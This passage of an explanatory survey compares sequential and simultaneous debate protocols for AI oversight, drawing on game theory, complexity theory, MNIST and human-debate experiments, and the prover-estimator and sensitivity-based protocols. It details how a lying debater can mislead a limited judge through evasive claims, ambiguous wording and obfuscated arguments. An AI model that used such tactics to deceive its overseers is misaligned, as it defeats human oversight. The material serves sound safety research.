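Experts who are biased in the same direction have even less reason to expose each other. If both want a number that is too high, the second will gladly confirm the first one's exaggeration. Krishna and Morgan find that hearing both in turn is then never better than hearing one. When the biases are opposed, they find in the published paper that hearing both is always better, and that allowing rebuttal in a longer debate can reveal the whole truth. A likely reason is that a second speech lets expert 1 object as well. Expert 1 wants higher numbers, so its credible objections push the action up, and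 the low end of the scale leaves plenty of room to move up.

### How fragile is the comparison of reports?

In the simultaneous example, one expert says 10, the other says 5, and the judge chooses 30. This choice is sensible only if the judge believes the right number is 30, although neither expert said so. Game theory permits this belief because the experts' answers never differ when both are honest, so nothing contradicts it.

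Battaglini (1999), in a draft of *Multiple Referrals and Multidimensional Cheap Talk*, objects to equilibria of this kind. Suppose each expert has a small chance of being mistaken about the right number. Honest experts will then sometimes disagree, and a judge who hears 10 and 5 should conclude that one of them is probably right, so the threat of 30 is no longer believable. Battaglini finds that in problems with a single scale, even a tiny chance of error prevents full revelation.

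Battaglini points out that full revelation becomes much easier if the judge can commit in advance to choosing something bad for everyone whenever the reports disagree. Without that commitment, the judge has to do whatever seems best after hearing the reports.

In Battaglini's own solution, the judge asks about two things instead of one. Suppose a project needs a budget and a deadline. Expert 1 wants too large a budget but has no bias about the deadline, and expert 2 wants too late a deadline but has no bias about the budget. The judge asks expert 1 only about the deadline and expert 2 only about the budget, so neither has a reason to lie. The judge doesn't need to compare their answers or punish anyone.

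If the experts are biased on both dimensions of a question, the judge can often find one combination of the dimensions on which expert 1 wants the same thing as the judge, and another on which expert 2 does. Battaglini (2002) finds that full revelation of the experts' information is almost always possible with more than one expert and more than one dimension, however large the conflict of interest.

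This does not show that simultaneous speech is better. The 1999 draft proves that experts who report in turn can also reveal everything, if the directions in which they want to move the judge meet an extra condition. In the budget example, expert 2 learns nothing useful from hearing about the deadline first. But the draft's condition for simultaneous reports excludes experts who pull the judge in exactly opposite directions. If expert 1 wants a larger budget and a later deadline, and expert 2 wants the reverse to the same degree, any question that removes one expert's bias also removes the other's, so the judge has no second, independent question on which to trust either of them.

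### A little proof goes a long way

Lipman and Seppi (1995), in *Robust Inference in Communication Games with Partial Provability*, study the case between unlimited evidence and none, where speakers can prove some claims but not others. They ask when a judge in a sequential debate can always reach the truth while knowing very little about the speakers' preferences or strategies. They find that surprisingly little proof is enough if the judge knows the speakers want different things.

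In the ferry dispute, for example, suppose the ferry could have left at any of ten times, five before the storm warning and five after it. The harbour log has a separate entry ruling out each of the nine wrong times. To prove that the ferry left before the warning, a debater would have to produce five entries, one for each time after the warning.

If the debaters take turns, the judge needs at most one log entry to decide whether the ferry left before the warning. The debater arguing for "before" must name an exact departure time, and it wins unless its opponent can rule that time out. If the ferry did leave before the warning, the debater names the true time and nothing in the log contradicts it. If the ferry left later, any earlier time the debater names is false, and the opponent produces the entry that rules it out. The judge needs to know only that the opponent wants to win, not what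 strategy either debater uses.

This works only if the opponent hears the claim before choosing its evidence, as in Glazer and Rubinstein's list-and-refute procedure. Lipman and Seppi study only speakers who take turns, so their theorem does not show whether sequential or simultaneous speech is better. It does give conditions under which hearing the claim first is enough.

### What strict opposition changes

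| Model | What speakers can prove | Limit on speech | Speakers' interests | Finding on turn order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glazer and Rubinstein | Whatever they show | Two reports in all | Strictly opposed | Sequential is better under the best rules |
| Li and Norman | Anything, by tests they design | None | Almost any | Simultaneous is never less informative, under their conditions |
| Krishna and Morgan | Nothing | None on content | Each biased by some amount | Sequential only: one turn each cannot reveal everything |
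| Battaglini | Nothing | None on content | Biased in different directions | Both orders can reveal everything, given two dimensions |
| Lipman and Seppi | Some claims | Varies with what they can prove | Conflicting | Sequential only: a little proof can be enough |

Two AI systems rewarded for beating each other have strictly opposed interests, and this undermines both arguments for simultaneous speech.

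Comparing independent reports worked because disagreement could lead to an outcome that both experts disliked. A debate with a winner has no such outcome, because whatever hurts one debater helps the other. A judge could threaten to punish disagreement, but could punish only one side and would not know which had lied.

The problem is worse if debaters can prove nothing. Suppose the judge always reacts to the same speeches in the same way, and true claims are no easier to support than false ones. Each debater then has the same speeches available and the same reward for winning, whichever answer is correct. If both play as well as they can, each wins equally often whether it is right or wrong. With two equally likely answers, the judge is right half the time under any turn order. Krishna and Morgan's experts avoid this result only because the action they want depends on the truth. Debaters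 who want to win regardless of the truth can inform the judge only if they have checkable evidence or reasoning.

When strictly opposed debaters can provide unlimited evidence, the judge learns the truth regardless of turn order. Suppose the judge is 70% sure that debater A is right, will rule for whichever side seems more likely, and rules for debater B, which speaks last, if there is a tie. If A adds no evidence, B can choose a test that has a 60% chance of lowering the judge's confidence in A to 50% and a 40% chance of making the judge certain that A is right. A would then win only 40% of the time. A therefore reveals the truth immediately, because doing so lets it win 70% of the time.

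Li and Norman show more generally that every turn order reveals the whole truth if, at each uncertain belief where the judge might settle, at least one speaker would prefer the judge to learn the whole truth. In a debate with two possible verdicts, the side about to lose always prefers this, since the truth at least gives it a chance. Their example in which taking turns reveals less information needed speakers with more complicated preferences.

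This depends on the reward being a win or a loss. If each debater's reward were instead the judge's final probability that it was right, debater A would average 0.7 whatever tests the debaters chose, because a test that raises a rational judge's confidence in some cases has to lower it in others. Neither debater would then gain by revealing anything. Real AI debaters also usually read the evidence before deciding what to present, while Li and Norman's speakers commit to a test without knowing its result.

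Limits on speech bring AI debate closer to Glazer and Rubinstein's model. A debater with 150 words cannot present all the information it has, so it matters whether it can use those words to answer what the opponent has said. A fixed judge model also comes closer to committing to a rule than a legislature listening to lobbyists does, if it follows its written instructions. Both points favour letting at least one side hear the other, but only when the debater can support a true rebuttal better than a false one and the judge can tell the difference.

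The case for simultaneous speech is stronger when the debaters are less opposed to each other. In Elasky and colleagues' proposer-critic debates, the critic may agree with the proposer's solution. If a critic can gain by agreeing with a wrong solution, it is like the second expert in Krishna and Morgan's model when both experts are biased in the same direction, and hearing the proposer first makes it easier for the critic to confirm the error. Asking the critic for its own answer before it sees the solution would give the judge two independent reports to compare.

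## Alternating and simultaneous proofs before a limited judge

The economists' judges could understand whatever the speakers showed them, but Irving and colleagues assume a judge who can carry out only a short computation. The debaters can compute anything and say anything, true or false. Irving and colleagues work out which yes-or-no questions the judge can always get right if both debaters play perfectly. Which questions these are depends on how many times the debaters can respond to each other.

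A computation counts as short here if it runs in polynomial time, meaning its number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length, such as the square or cube. Alice argues for "yes" and Bob for "no".

### What each extra speech adds

Without a debate, the judge can answer only the questions in P, those that a polynomial-time computation can settle. After one speech by Alice, it can answer those in NP, where every "yes" has a proof short enough for the judge to check. If Alice claims that 40 vehicles will fit on a ferry, she can show a loading plan. The judge might never have found the plan itself, but it can check that no two vehicles overlap. If no plan works, nothing Alice shows will pass this check.

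Two speeches let the judge decide questions in the second level of what complexity theorists call the polynomial hierarchy, a class written Σ₂P. These questions have the form "is there an *x* such that, for every *y*, the judge's check succeeds?" Alice chooses *x*, and Bob hears it before choosing *y*. If the answer is yes, Alice can choose an *x* that no *y* defeats. If the answer is no, every *x* has some *y* that defeats it, and Bob needs only one that defeats the *x* Alice chose.

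Each further speech adds a "there is" or a "for every", alternating between the two, so *n* speeches give the *n*th level of the hierarchy. If the number of speeches can grow polynomially with the length of the question, the judge can decide questions in PSPACE, the class of questions a computer can answer with polynomial memory and unlimited time. Irving and colleagues could prove this in a few lines because complexity theorists had already proved most of what they needed. *Games, Complexity Classes, and Approximation Algorithms* (Feigenbaum, 1998) describes the original result, by Chandra, Kozen and Stockmeyer, as two players arguing before a referee who reads the whole transcript and decides who is right.

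A small game shows why the reply matters. Suppose a harbour has three channels and two ferries, and silt may close any two channels. Alice claims that the harbour can assign the ferries to channels so that at least one can always sail. She is the liar, because silt can close whichever channels the ferries use. Alice names a channel for each ferry, Bob names two channels to close, and the judge checks whether a ferry can still sail.

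| Order | What happens | How often the truth-teller wins |
|---|---|---|
| Alice first | Bob closes the channels she named | Always |
| Both at once | Alice picks two different channels at random, and Bob has to guess which two | One time in three |
| Bob first | Alice puts a ferry in the channel he left open | Never |

When Bob goes first, the debate instead settles whether every closure leaves some plan that works, which is true. A sequential debate this short therefore helps only if its designer puts the speeches in the right order. With a third speech, the judge could ignore the first one and so get either order.

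In a harbour this small, Bob could also win without hearing Alice's plan, if the judge accepted the general argument that two ferries use at most two channels and silt can close any two. He needs to hear the plan only when no short argument covers every possible plan. That could happen in a harbour with hundreds of channels and complicated rules about which ones close at the same time.

### Narrowing a dispute to one step

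Irving and colleagues illustrate a longer debate by counting primes. Suppose Alice claims there are seven primes below 16, when there are six (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13). She has to say how many of her seven are in each half of the range, and Bob picks a half to challenge. They repeat this on the half he picked until one number is left.

| Range in dispute | Alice's claim | True count | How Alice splits it | Bob challenges |
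|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–15 | 7 | 6 | 4 in 0–7, 3 in 8–15 | 8–15 |
| 8–15 | 3 | 2 | 1 in 8–11, 2 in 12–15 | 12–15 |
| 12–15 | 2 | 1 | 1 in 12–13, 1 in 14–15 | 14–15 |
| 14–15 | 1 | 0 | 14 is not prime, 15 is | 15 |

The judge divides 15 by 3 and rules for Bob. Alice cannot avoid this, because if her total is false, her count for at least one half must also be false. If she had given the true count, Bob would have had nothing false to challenge. Doubling the range adds only one more split, so a dispute about all the numbers below 2¹⁰⁰ takes 100 splits, some addition and one primality test.

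Bob only rebuts in this debate. If he had to choose a half at the same time as Alice split the range, and she could hide the extra prime in either half, he would have a 1 in 2 chance of following it each time and a 1 in 2¹⁰⁰ chance of following it through 100 splits.

The judge needs to read very little of the debate. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, measure the judge's work by the number of bits of the debate it has to inspect. If a circuit of *s* logic gates could compute the answer, log₂ *s* + 3 bits are enough, or about 23 bits for a million gates.

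### One speech each, unseen

Now suppose each debater makes a single speech without seeing the other's, and the debate ends. Russell and Sundaram (1995), in *Symmetric Alternation Captures BPP*, defined the class of questions that a polynomial-time judge can still always get right, and called it S₂P. Let *L* be the set of questions whose answer is yes. Then *L* is in S₂P if there is a polynomial-time judge *A*, and a polynomial limit on the length of speeches, such that for every question *x*:

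- if *x* is in *L*, Alice has a speech *y* such that *A*(*x*, *y*, *z*) = 1 for every speech *z* that Bob could make;
- if *x* is not in *L*, Bob has a speech *z* such that *A*(*x*, *y*, *z*) = 0 for every speech *y* that Alice could make.

Here 1 is a verdict for Alice and 0 a verdict for Bob. *Complexity Class of the Week* (2002), a blog post about S₂P, pictures a table with a row for everything Alice could say and a column for everything Bob could say. When the answer is yes, some row must be all ones, and when it is no, some column must be all zeros. For the harbour, the table looks like this if we leave out the plans that put both ferries in one channel:

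| Alice uses | Bob closes 1 and 2 | Bob closes 2 and 3 | Bob closes 1 and 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 and 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 and 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Every row contains a zero, so Bob can always win if he hears Alice's speech first. But no column is all zeros, so none of his speeches is guaranteed to win if he can't hear hers first. This judge therefore does not meet the definition.

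Sequential debate can decide every question in S₂P, whoever speaks first. If the answer is yes, Alice has a speech that beats everything Bob could say, so she wins whether she speaks before or after him. If the answer is no, Bob has such a speech. S₂P is therefore contained in both Σ₂P, where Alice speaks first, and Π₂P, where Bob does. This argument does not show that simultaneous debate can decide every question that sequential debate can, because the second speaker in a sequential debate needs only a reply that beats the speech it has heard.

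Nobody has proved that this difference ever affects what a judge can decide. Russell and Sundaram thought it unlikely that S₂P includes everything that both orders can decide. As indirect evidence, they constructed an "oracle", a device that instantly answers certain questions for the judge, with which it does not. Their proof covered only judges that use the oracle in a restricted way. *Complexity Class of the Week* reports a later oracle that separates the classes without that restriction. Such results rule out some ways of proving the classes equal, but they do not show that the classes differ without an oracle. If S₂P equaled Σ₂P, the hierarchy would collapse to its second level, and increasing the number of speeches from two to any larger fixed number would not let the judge decide anything more.

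### What unseen speeches can still settle

A reply is sometimes unnecessary. In another example from Irving and colleagues, Alice and Bob each name a holiday destination and the judge picks the better one. If the judge can rank any two destinations, a debater who names the best one never loses, whether or not the debaters hear each other.

The reply becomes useful when the judge cannot rank the destinations unaided. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Bali seems better because it is warmer, until Alice points out that a passport will not arrive in time. Bob answers that the expedited service takes only two weeks. Alice could hardly have raised the passport problem in her opening, because she would have had to list the flaws of every other destination. She also cannot switch to Hawaii after Bob names Bali, because a debater who changes its answer loses.

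Russell and Sundaram show that simultaneous speeches can also settle long chains of NP questions, even when each question depends on the answers to earlier ones. Each debater submits a complete list of answers, with a proof for every "yes". The judge finds the first answer on which the lists differ. Since all earlier answers match, both debaters are answering the same question there, and one says yes. The judge checks that debater's proof and rules for that debater only if the proof holds. Krishna and Morgan's judge also compared independent reports but had to respond to a mismatch without knowing who had lied, whereas this judge can use the mismatch to decide which proof to check.

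Secrecy itself does not let the judge decide more questions in this setting. The definition of S₂P requires a speech that would win even if the opponent had read it. Debaters could instead choose speeches at random so that the opponent could not predict them, but Fortnow, Impagliazzo and colleagues show in *On the Complexity of Succinct Zero-Sum Games* that a judge can estimate who is favoured in such a game without leaving S₂P (strictly, a version of S₂P that ignores games too close to call). Each debater submits a list of speeches instead of one, and the judge pairs every speech on one list with every speech on the other and counts who wins more often. If speeches are 1,000 bits long, a list of about 35,000 is enough to come within ten percentage points of the best random strategy. The length of the list is polynomial, but impractical for a human judge to read.

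The S₂P limit applies only to a single round. In a two-round simultaneous debate, Bob reads Alice's first speech before he writes his second. A judge who ignores Bob's first speech and Alice's second is therefore judging a two-speech sequential debate. Simultaneous debate can reproduce any sequential debate this way with twice as many rounds, so it can also decide everything in PSPACE.

Sequential turns add only one chance to rebut, so counting those chances doesn't reveal this drawback of simultaneous debate. Over three rounds, the longest chain in which each speech answers the one before it has three speeches in a simultaneous debate and six in a sequential one. Turn order matters most when the judge can see the truth only after an objection, a reply, and an answer to that reply.

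### A judge who asks private questions

In a refereed game, the judge also takes part. It sends each debater a private question, often chosen at random, and reads the answers. Neither debater sees the other's question or answer. According to Feigenbaum, *Making Games Short* (Feige and Kilian, 1997) shows that one private question and answer for each debater is enough to decide everything in PSPACE, and that polynomially many are enough for EXP, the class of problems a computer can solve in exponential time. The judge in these games need only be right with high probability.

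| Format | What a debater has seen when it speaks | What the judge can decide |
|---|---|---|
| One unseen speech each | Only the original question | S₂P |
| Two alternating speeches, Alice first | Bob has heard Alice | Σ₂P |
| Polynomially many alternating speeches | Everything said so far | PSPACE |
| One private question and answer each | Its own question | PSPACE |
| Polynomially many private questions and answers | Its own exchanges with the judge | EXP |

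The label RG(1) means S₂P in *Complexity limitations on one-turn quantum refereed games* (Ghosh and Watrous, 2020) but PSPACE in Feige and Kilian's earlier paper, because the two papers count turns differently. Ghosh and Watrous count the judge's question and the debater's answer as two turns, while Feige and Kilian count them as one round. *Interactive proofs with competing teams of no-signaling provers* (Gutoski, 2010) lists the exact power of these games for a fixed number of turns above two as an open problem.

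Private questions help because a debater cannot tailor its answer to a question it has not seen. According to Gutoski and Watrous (2004), in *Quantum Interactive Proofs with Competing Provers*, Feige and Kilian's proof for EXP uses arithmetization. This technique turns a logical claim into a claim about polynomials, and two different polynomials of degree 10 agree at no more than 10 points. If a debater has committed to a false polynomial, there is at least a 99.999% chance that it differs from the true one at a point drawn at random from a million. A debater who knew the point in advance could choose a false polynomial that matched the true one there.

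A debate in which neither side hears the other can be as powerful as a long alternating one if the judge gives each side something to respond to. It is less clear how a judge could do this with ordinary arguments, because a false account of a meeting can match the true one on nearly every detail, and a random question would probably not expose the lie.

### The digit-image experiment of 2018

Irving and colleagues also ran a small experiment without language models, which is now mainly of historical interest. Two debaters saw an image from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, but the judge did not. One debater defended the correct digit and the other a wrong one. They took turns showing the judge one non-black pixel at a time, up to a total of four or six, instead of making arguments. They could not lie about a pixel, but the debater defending the wrong digit could choose misleading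 ones.

The judge was a small neural network that the experimenters had trained to recognise digits from randomly chosen pixels. The debaters needed no training because they chose each pixel with a search program, which played out 10,000 possible continuations and used the judge to evaluate the results.

In the main version, the liar committed to a wrong digit at the start, and the judge chose whichever of the two digits fitted the pixels better. The experimenters tried all nine wrong digits for each image, averaged repeated games to reduce noise from the search, and counted a win for the truth-teller only if it beat all nine. In the version without commitment, the judge chose from all ten digits and the liar won if the judge chose any wrong one, so the liar could switch to a different wrong digit as the pixels appeared.

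| Pixels | Judge alone, random pixels | First to move | Truth-teller wins, no commitment | Truth-teller wins, liar committed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | Truth-teller | 51.0% | 83.8% |
| 4 | 48.2% | Liar | 68.4% | 86.7% |
| 6 | 59.4% | Truth-teller | 67.4% | 87.4% |
| 6 | 59.4% | Liar | 81.5% | 90.4% |

Debate with commitment raised the judge's accuracy, averaged over both orders, from 48.2% to 85.2% with four pixels and from 59.4% to 88.9% with six. Without commitment, accuracy reached only 59.7% and 74.4%.

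The truth-teller did better in every case when it moved second. Irving and colleagues explain that the second player can always copy a winning strategy for the first player by ignoring its opponent's latest move. Without commitment, moving second gained the truth-teller 17.4 percentage points with four pixels and 14.1 with six. With commitment, it gained about 3 points in both cases. Once the liar had fixed its answer, the truth-teller already knew most of what it needed to rebut, so seeing one more pixel before moving made less difference.

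The experiment does not show how much of the gain came from taking turns. It had no simultaneous condition, and the second player always had the last move as well as the extra information. The comparison with random pixels also favors debate, because a truth-teller choosing half of the pixels would probably help the judge even without seeing the liar's choices.

Some lies succeeded because the rules excluded the evidence against them. The judge was especially easy to convince that a 5 was an 8 or that a 4 was a 9. A black pixel where an 8 has a stroke would have disproved the first claim, but the debaters could reveal only non-black pixels.

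Irving and colleagues also built a version for people, in which two debaters discuss whether a hidden photograph shows a cat or a dog and each can reveal one pixel. If Alice falsely claims that a pixel is green, Bob can reveal it and win, so if he doesn't, the judge can take that as an admission that she is right. Glazer and Rubinstein's judge drew the same kind of conclusion when a reply skipped Wednesday. Irving and colleagues played this version only informally, and reported that lying was extremely difficult once the players knew the game.

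### What the proofs assume

The proofs assume a judge that is limited but never makes a mistake. This assumption matters because a long debate rests the entire verdict on one step, and the liar has some choice over which step that is. Suppose the judge in the prime-counting game is right about all 16 numbers except 15, which it believes is prime. This one error makes the verdict wrong whether Alice lies or tells the truth. If she claims an extra prime, she can hide it at 15, as before, but now she wins. If she truthfully claims six primes, Bob can steer the debate to 15 and beat her.

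The proofs also assume that the debate runs until there is nothing left to say. Real debates stop at a limit, and a judge that changes its mind after every speech will side with whoever spoke last. Irving and colleagues suggest checking for this by asking the judge's opinion after different speeches. The debate is not working if that opinion still swings back and forth at the end.

The least realistic assumption is that finding an argument takes no computation. To know which half of a range to challenge, Bob has to know how many primes are in it. For numbers near 2¹⁰⁰⁰, the fastest counting method that Irving and colleagues cite would need roughly 2⁵⁰⁰ steps, far more than any real system could carry out. Alice could then make a false claim that Bob cannot locate, even though the rules give him every chance to reply. Later work such as *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025)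 therefore looks for protocols that suit debaters with limited computation.

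## Recursive protocols that make a debater commit before being challenged

In the prime-counting debate, Alice had to split her claim before Bob chose which half to attack. Later protocols use the same order but must work with debaters who cannot compute everything. When researchers first tried this order with people, some liars avoided committing to anything precise, while others committed to an argument so long that nobody could find the mistake.

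### Pinning down an evasive debater

In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported on debates between people about tricky physics problems. One expert defended the right answer and another defended a wrong one, before a judge who knew less physics. To qualify, a judge had to answer all five questions on a critical-reasoning test correctly and get at least one easy physics question wrong.

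In free conversation, the liar could avoid precise answers and steer the debate away from the weak part of its argument. Barnes and Christiano therefore divided the debate into rounds. Each debater stated a set of claims and could object to the other's, and the next round covered only one disputed claim. Whoever won the last round won the debate. They worried about first- and last-mover advantages, so they had both debaters write their claims at the same time and then their objections at the same time, which meant each objection still came after the claim it answered.

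These rules created new ways to cheat. A liar could make several claims that were each true but misleading together, which left the truth-teller with no single claim to attack. Barnes and Christiano therefore added a question to every round about which answer the claims favoured overall, and the truth-teller could choose it as the next topic. A liar could also keep choosing the same topic whenever it had the choice, so that the debate never reached a claim simple enough to judge. To discourage this, Barnes and Christiano deducted a small part of a debater's score for choosing the topic.

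Counting only wins also rewarded exaggeration. Suppose a claim has a 98% chance of being true, and the truth-teller says so while the liar says 99.99%. If the judge prefers the debater whose figure turns out closer, the liar wins 98% of the time. Barnes and Christiano instead scored each debater by how much probability it had given to the actual outcome. The liar then gains a little in 98 cases out of 100 but loses so much in the other two that it does worse on average than the truth-teller.

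Ambiguous words were harder to deal with. In the ferry dispute, the liar might argue that the harbour office had "a warning" by 14:00, so the ferry, which left at 14:10, left after the warning. If the truth-teller attacks the first claim, the liar says "warning" meant the routine forecast, which did arrive by 14:00. If the truth-teller attacks the second, the liar says it meant the storm warning.

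Barnes and Christiano's solution was cross-examination. Whenever a debater makes a claim, the protocol saves a copy of that debater. The opponent can later ask the copy what the claim meant and show the judge the answer. The copy has no information about which part of the argument is now under attack, so it cannot choose the more convenient meaning. If it answers "the forecast", the truth-teller attacks the second claim, and if it answers "the storm warning", the truth-teller attacks the first. If different copies give different answers, the judge can see the contradiction. In the debates between people, a teammate who had read the transcript only up to the disputed claim could stand in for the copy.

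Cross-examination uses an unusual turn order in which the questioner has seen the whole debate but the debater answering has seen only the beginning. Feige and Kilian's private questions worked for a similar reason.

### When nobody can find the flaw

Forcing a dishonest debater to commit does not help if nobody can tell where its argument goes wrong. Barnes and Christiano call this the obfuscated-argument problem. Both debaters know the conclusion is false, so at least one step must be false too, but neither knows which.

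RSA-2048, for example, is a 617-digit product of two primes. A quick test shows that it is not prime, but does not reveal its factors. Suppose the liar says that it is prime, divides the possible factors into two ranges and claims that neither range contains a factor. The truth-teller knows that at least one of these claims is false, but it can't always tell which, because then it could factor the number, which neither debater can do. So it has to guess, and it would need to guess correctly about 1,000 times in a row to reach the smaller factor. Hearing each split saved Bob from guessing in the prime-counting debate, but it does not help here.

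A liar can build such an argument without knowing where the flaw is. Suppose it wants to defend a false statement F. It picks a statement A that both debaters think is equally likely to be true or false, and claims both "A" and "if A, then F". Exactly one of these is false. If A is true, the second claim is false, and if A is false, the first is. (In logic, an "if" statement with a false condition counts as true.) A similar trick splits each of these claims in two without adding another false one. After ten rounds of splitting, there are 1,024 claims and only one is false. A judge who checked 20 at random would find the false one about 2% of the time.

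The judge can't distrust an argument just because the opponent says it must contain a mistake somewhere, since a liar can say the same about a true argument. True arguments in the physics debates were also long. One had about 30 claims with less than half of it written out, and the judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a claim to side with the truth-teller. As far as Barnes and Christiano could tell, they could construct an obfuscated argument for every physics question they were studying, but they had not systematically tested whether other experts could find the flaws.

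Barnes and Christiano concluded that debate can be trusted only when random checking would be enough to find a flaw. The argument must be either short enough to check or robust enough that only many flaws would make its conclusion wrong.

### Writing out the whole argument

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) limits the length of the argument. It calls a debate doubly efficient if the truth-teller can win in polynomial time, even against a liar with unlimited computing power, and the judge's work is also limited. The number of human judgements should ideally stay the same however long the argument is.

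They prove that such debates can settle any question that a polynomial-time computation could settle with the help of human judgements. If Alice drafts a long contract, for example, a person only has to judge a small, fixed number of passages. Their formal definition uses simultaneous rounds, but debaters can still take turns by sending empty messages.

If debaters have to write out the whole argument, in enough detail for a person to judge any step, the truth-teller no longer has to find a flaw in an argument that nobody has fully worked out. But the whole argument can be enormous. If each claim splits into nine subclaims, ten levels deep, there are about 3.5 billion claims at the bottom. Recursive debate is attractive because it would examine only ten of the splits, whereas this requirement means writing out all of them.

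### Estimating instead of locating

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* returns to recursive debate but gives Bob an easier job. Alice, the prover, still breaks her claim into subclaims. Bob, the estimator, only has to say how likely each subclaim is to be true, without finding the false one. Alice then has to show where his estimates are wrong. If neither debater can find the flaw in an obfuscated argument, Alice can't show this, and her argument fails.

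Suppose Alice claims that most of a ferry's nine sailings last week left on time. The subclaims are that the first sailing left on time, that the second did, and so on. The debate proceeds as follows:

1. Alice answers the question. Bob estimates the probability that the correct answer is "yes".
2. Alice sees Bob's estimate and bets that it is too high, too low or about right. She also breaks the claim into subclaims.
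3. Bob sees the subclaims and estimates how likely each combination of answers to them is. Alice's bet is not among the things he bases this on.
4. The protocol draws a set of answers at random, using Bob's probabilities, and works out whether they would make the original claim true. If this result is higher or lower than Bob's earlier estimate, Alice gains if she bet in the right direction and loses if she bet in the wrong one.
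5. Alice looks at Bob's estimates and picks one subclaim. The debate continues on that subclaim from step 2.
6. When the debate reaches a claim that a person can judge, Alice makes a last bet, and the person's judgement replaces the random draw.

Before the person judges, a copy of Alice that has not seen the debate supplies the facts that the last claim rests on. As in cross-examination, this stops Alice from changing the facts to suit whichever subclaim is in dispute.

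Bob loses whatever Alice gains. With *k* levels still to go, her reward is (1/ρ)ᵏ × bet × (result − Bob's estimate). The bet is 1 for "too low", −1 for "too high" and 0 for "about right", and the result is 1 if the claim comes out true and 0 otherwise. The stakes therefore grow by a factor of ρ at each level. Alice also receives a small opening reward if a random draw from Bob's first estimate matches her answer. In a debate with *d* levels of subclaims, this reward is (1/ρ)ᵈ⁺¹.

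The number ρ measures how fragile the argument is. A breakdown is "ρ-stable" if the overall result is wrong with probability at most ρε whenever each subclaim is wrong with probability at most ε. Suppose each subclaim says whether one of nine sailings left on time, and six did. Reversing the majority would take errors in at least two of those six subclaims. If a random pair of the six were always wrong, the result would always be wrong, although each of the six would be wrong only a third of the time, so ρ is 3.

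A debate with one level, where the stakes are 1/9, 1/3 and 1, shows how the bets protect a truthful Alice. Alice is right, but Bob says that her claim has only a 40% chance of being true, so she bets "too low". If Bob then gives honest estimates for the sailings, the claim always comes out true, and she gains (1 − 0.4)/3 = 0.2. To avoid this, he has to give estimates that make the claim false 60% of the time. The smallest change that does this is to lower his estimate for each of the six on-time sailings from 100% to 80%. Alice then picks one of them and bets "too low" again. The person confirms that it left on time, and she gains 1 − 0.8 = 0.2. Bob loses 0.2 either way, while his low first estimate saved him only about 0.07 of the opening reward.

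Now suppose Alice is wrong and uses an obfuscated argument. Her claim depends on ten subclaims all being true, and one is false, but neither debater knows which. Bob says that her claim is false and that exactly one subclaim is false, with each equally likely to be the one, so he gives each a 90% chance of being true. His estimates are consistent with each other, so Alice gains nothing from the random draw. If she picks one subclaim and bets that 90% is too low, she gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 the other time, which averages to zero.

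*Avoiding Obfuscation* proves two results that extend these examples to longer debates. First, if Alice can answer every subclaim correctly and her breakdown is ρ-stable, telling the truth earns her an average reward of at least (1/ρ)ᵈ⁺¹ whatever Bob does. Second, wrong answers lower the reward Alice can guarantee herself. For any strategy she uses, Bob has one that limits her average reward to (1/ρ)ᵈ⁺¹ times the share of questions she answers correctly, plus an error he can shrink with more computation.

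Only the first result needs stability. If every breakdown that Alice can find is fragile, she may lose even though she is right, but fragility does not help her win when she is wrong. An earlier version of the paper defined stability differently and had an error in its main proof. Three researchers who joined as co-authors found the error and corrected it in the July 2026 version.

### Checking whether an argument is too fragile

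Those three researchers and Brown-Cohen then designed a simpler protocol for the same class of problems. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) starts from the observation that mathematicians already knew ρ as fractional block sensitivity.

Fractional block sensitivity is calculated from the sets of Alice's subclaim answers that would change the overall result if every answer in the set were reversed. Each set gets a weight of zero or more, and the weights of the sets containing any one answer can add up to at most 1. The fractional block sensitivity is the largest total weight possible within these limits. When Alice says that six of nine sailings were on time, any two of the six form such a set. There are 15 pairs, and each sailing belongs to five of them, so each pair can have a weight of 1/5. The total is 3, and using larger sets cannot increase it.

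| Alice's claim and answers | Fewest wrong answers needed to make the result wrong | Fractional block sensitivity | Bob's chance of picking a wrong answer, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most sailings on time: all nine were | 5 | 1.8 | 56% |
| Most sailings on time: six were | 2 | 3 | 33% |
| Most sailings on time: five were | 1 | 5 | 20% |
| Every sailing on time: all nine were | 1 | 9 | 11% |

The last column applies when Alice's overall claim is false and Bob picks at random from the sailings that she says were on time. It is always 1 divided by the sensitivity. The debate uses this fact as follows:

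1. Alice answers the question, breaks it into subclaims and answers each of them. If these answers do not support her overall answer, she loses.
2. Bob calculates the fractional block sensitivity of her answers. If it is above a limit ρ set in advance, Alice loses.
3. Otherwise, Bob picks a subclaim at random, with probabilities that come from the same calculation. If Alice says six sailings were on time, each of those six has a one in six chance.
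4. The debate continues on that subclaim, and Alice has to defend the answer she has already given.
5. After *d* levels, a person judges the last claim. Alice wins if her answer matches the person's.

If Alice can answer every subclaim and find a breakdown below the limit at each level, she always wins by telling the truth. If her first answer is wrong, she loses with a probability of at least 1/ρᵈ, however she plays. With three levels and ρ = 3, that minimum is 1 in 27. Because a truthful Alice never loses under these conditions, the judge can repeat the debate and reject her answer after a single loss. Even at the minimum probability, a hundred debates would catch a false answer about 98% of the time, although the full argument has 729 claims at its lowest level.

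Alice has to answer before Bob picks a subclaim, because if she knew his choice, she could answer that subclaim truthfully and lie about the others. It matters less whether Bob sees her answers before he picks. If he knew the list of sailings but not her answers, he could pick from all nine, and his chance of finding a wrong answer would be at least two in nine instead of three in nine. Over three levels, his chance of catching her would fall from 1 in 27 to about 1 in 91.

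### What Bob has to know about Alice

In both protocols, a truthful Alice can use the same strategy against any Bob, so she doesn't need to predict how he will attack. The protocols differ when Alice is wrong and Bob is telling the truth.

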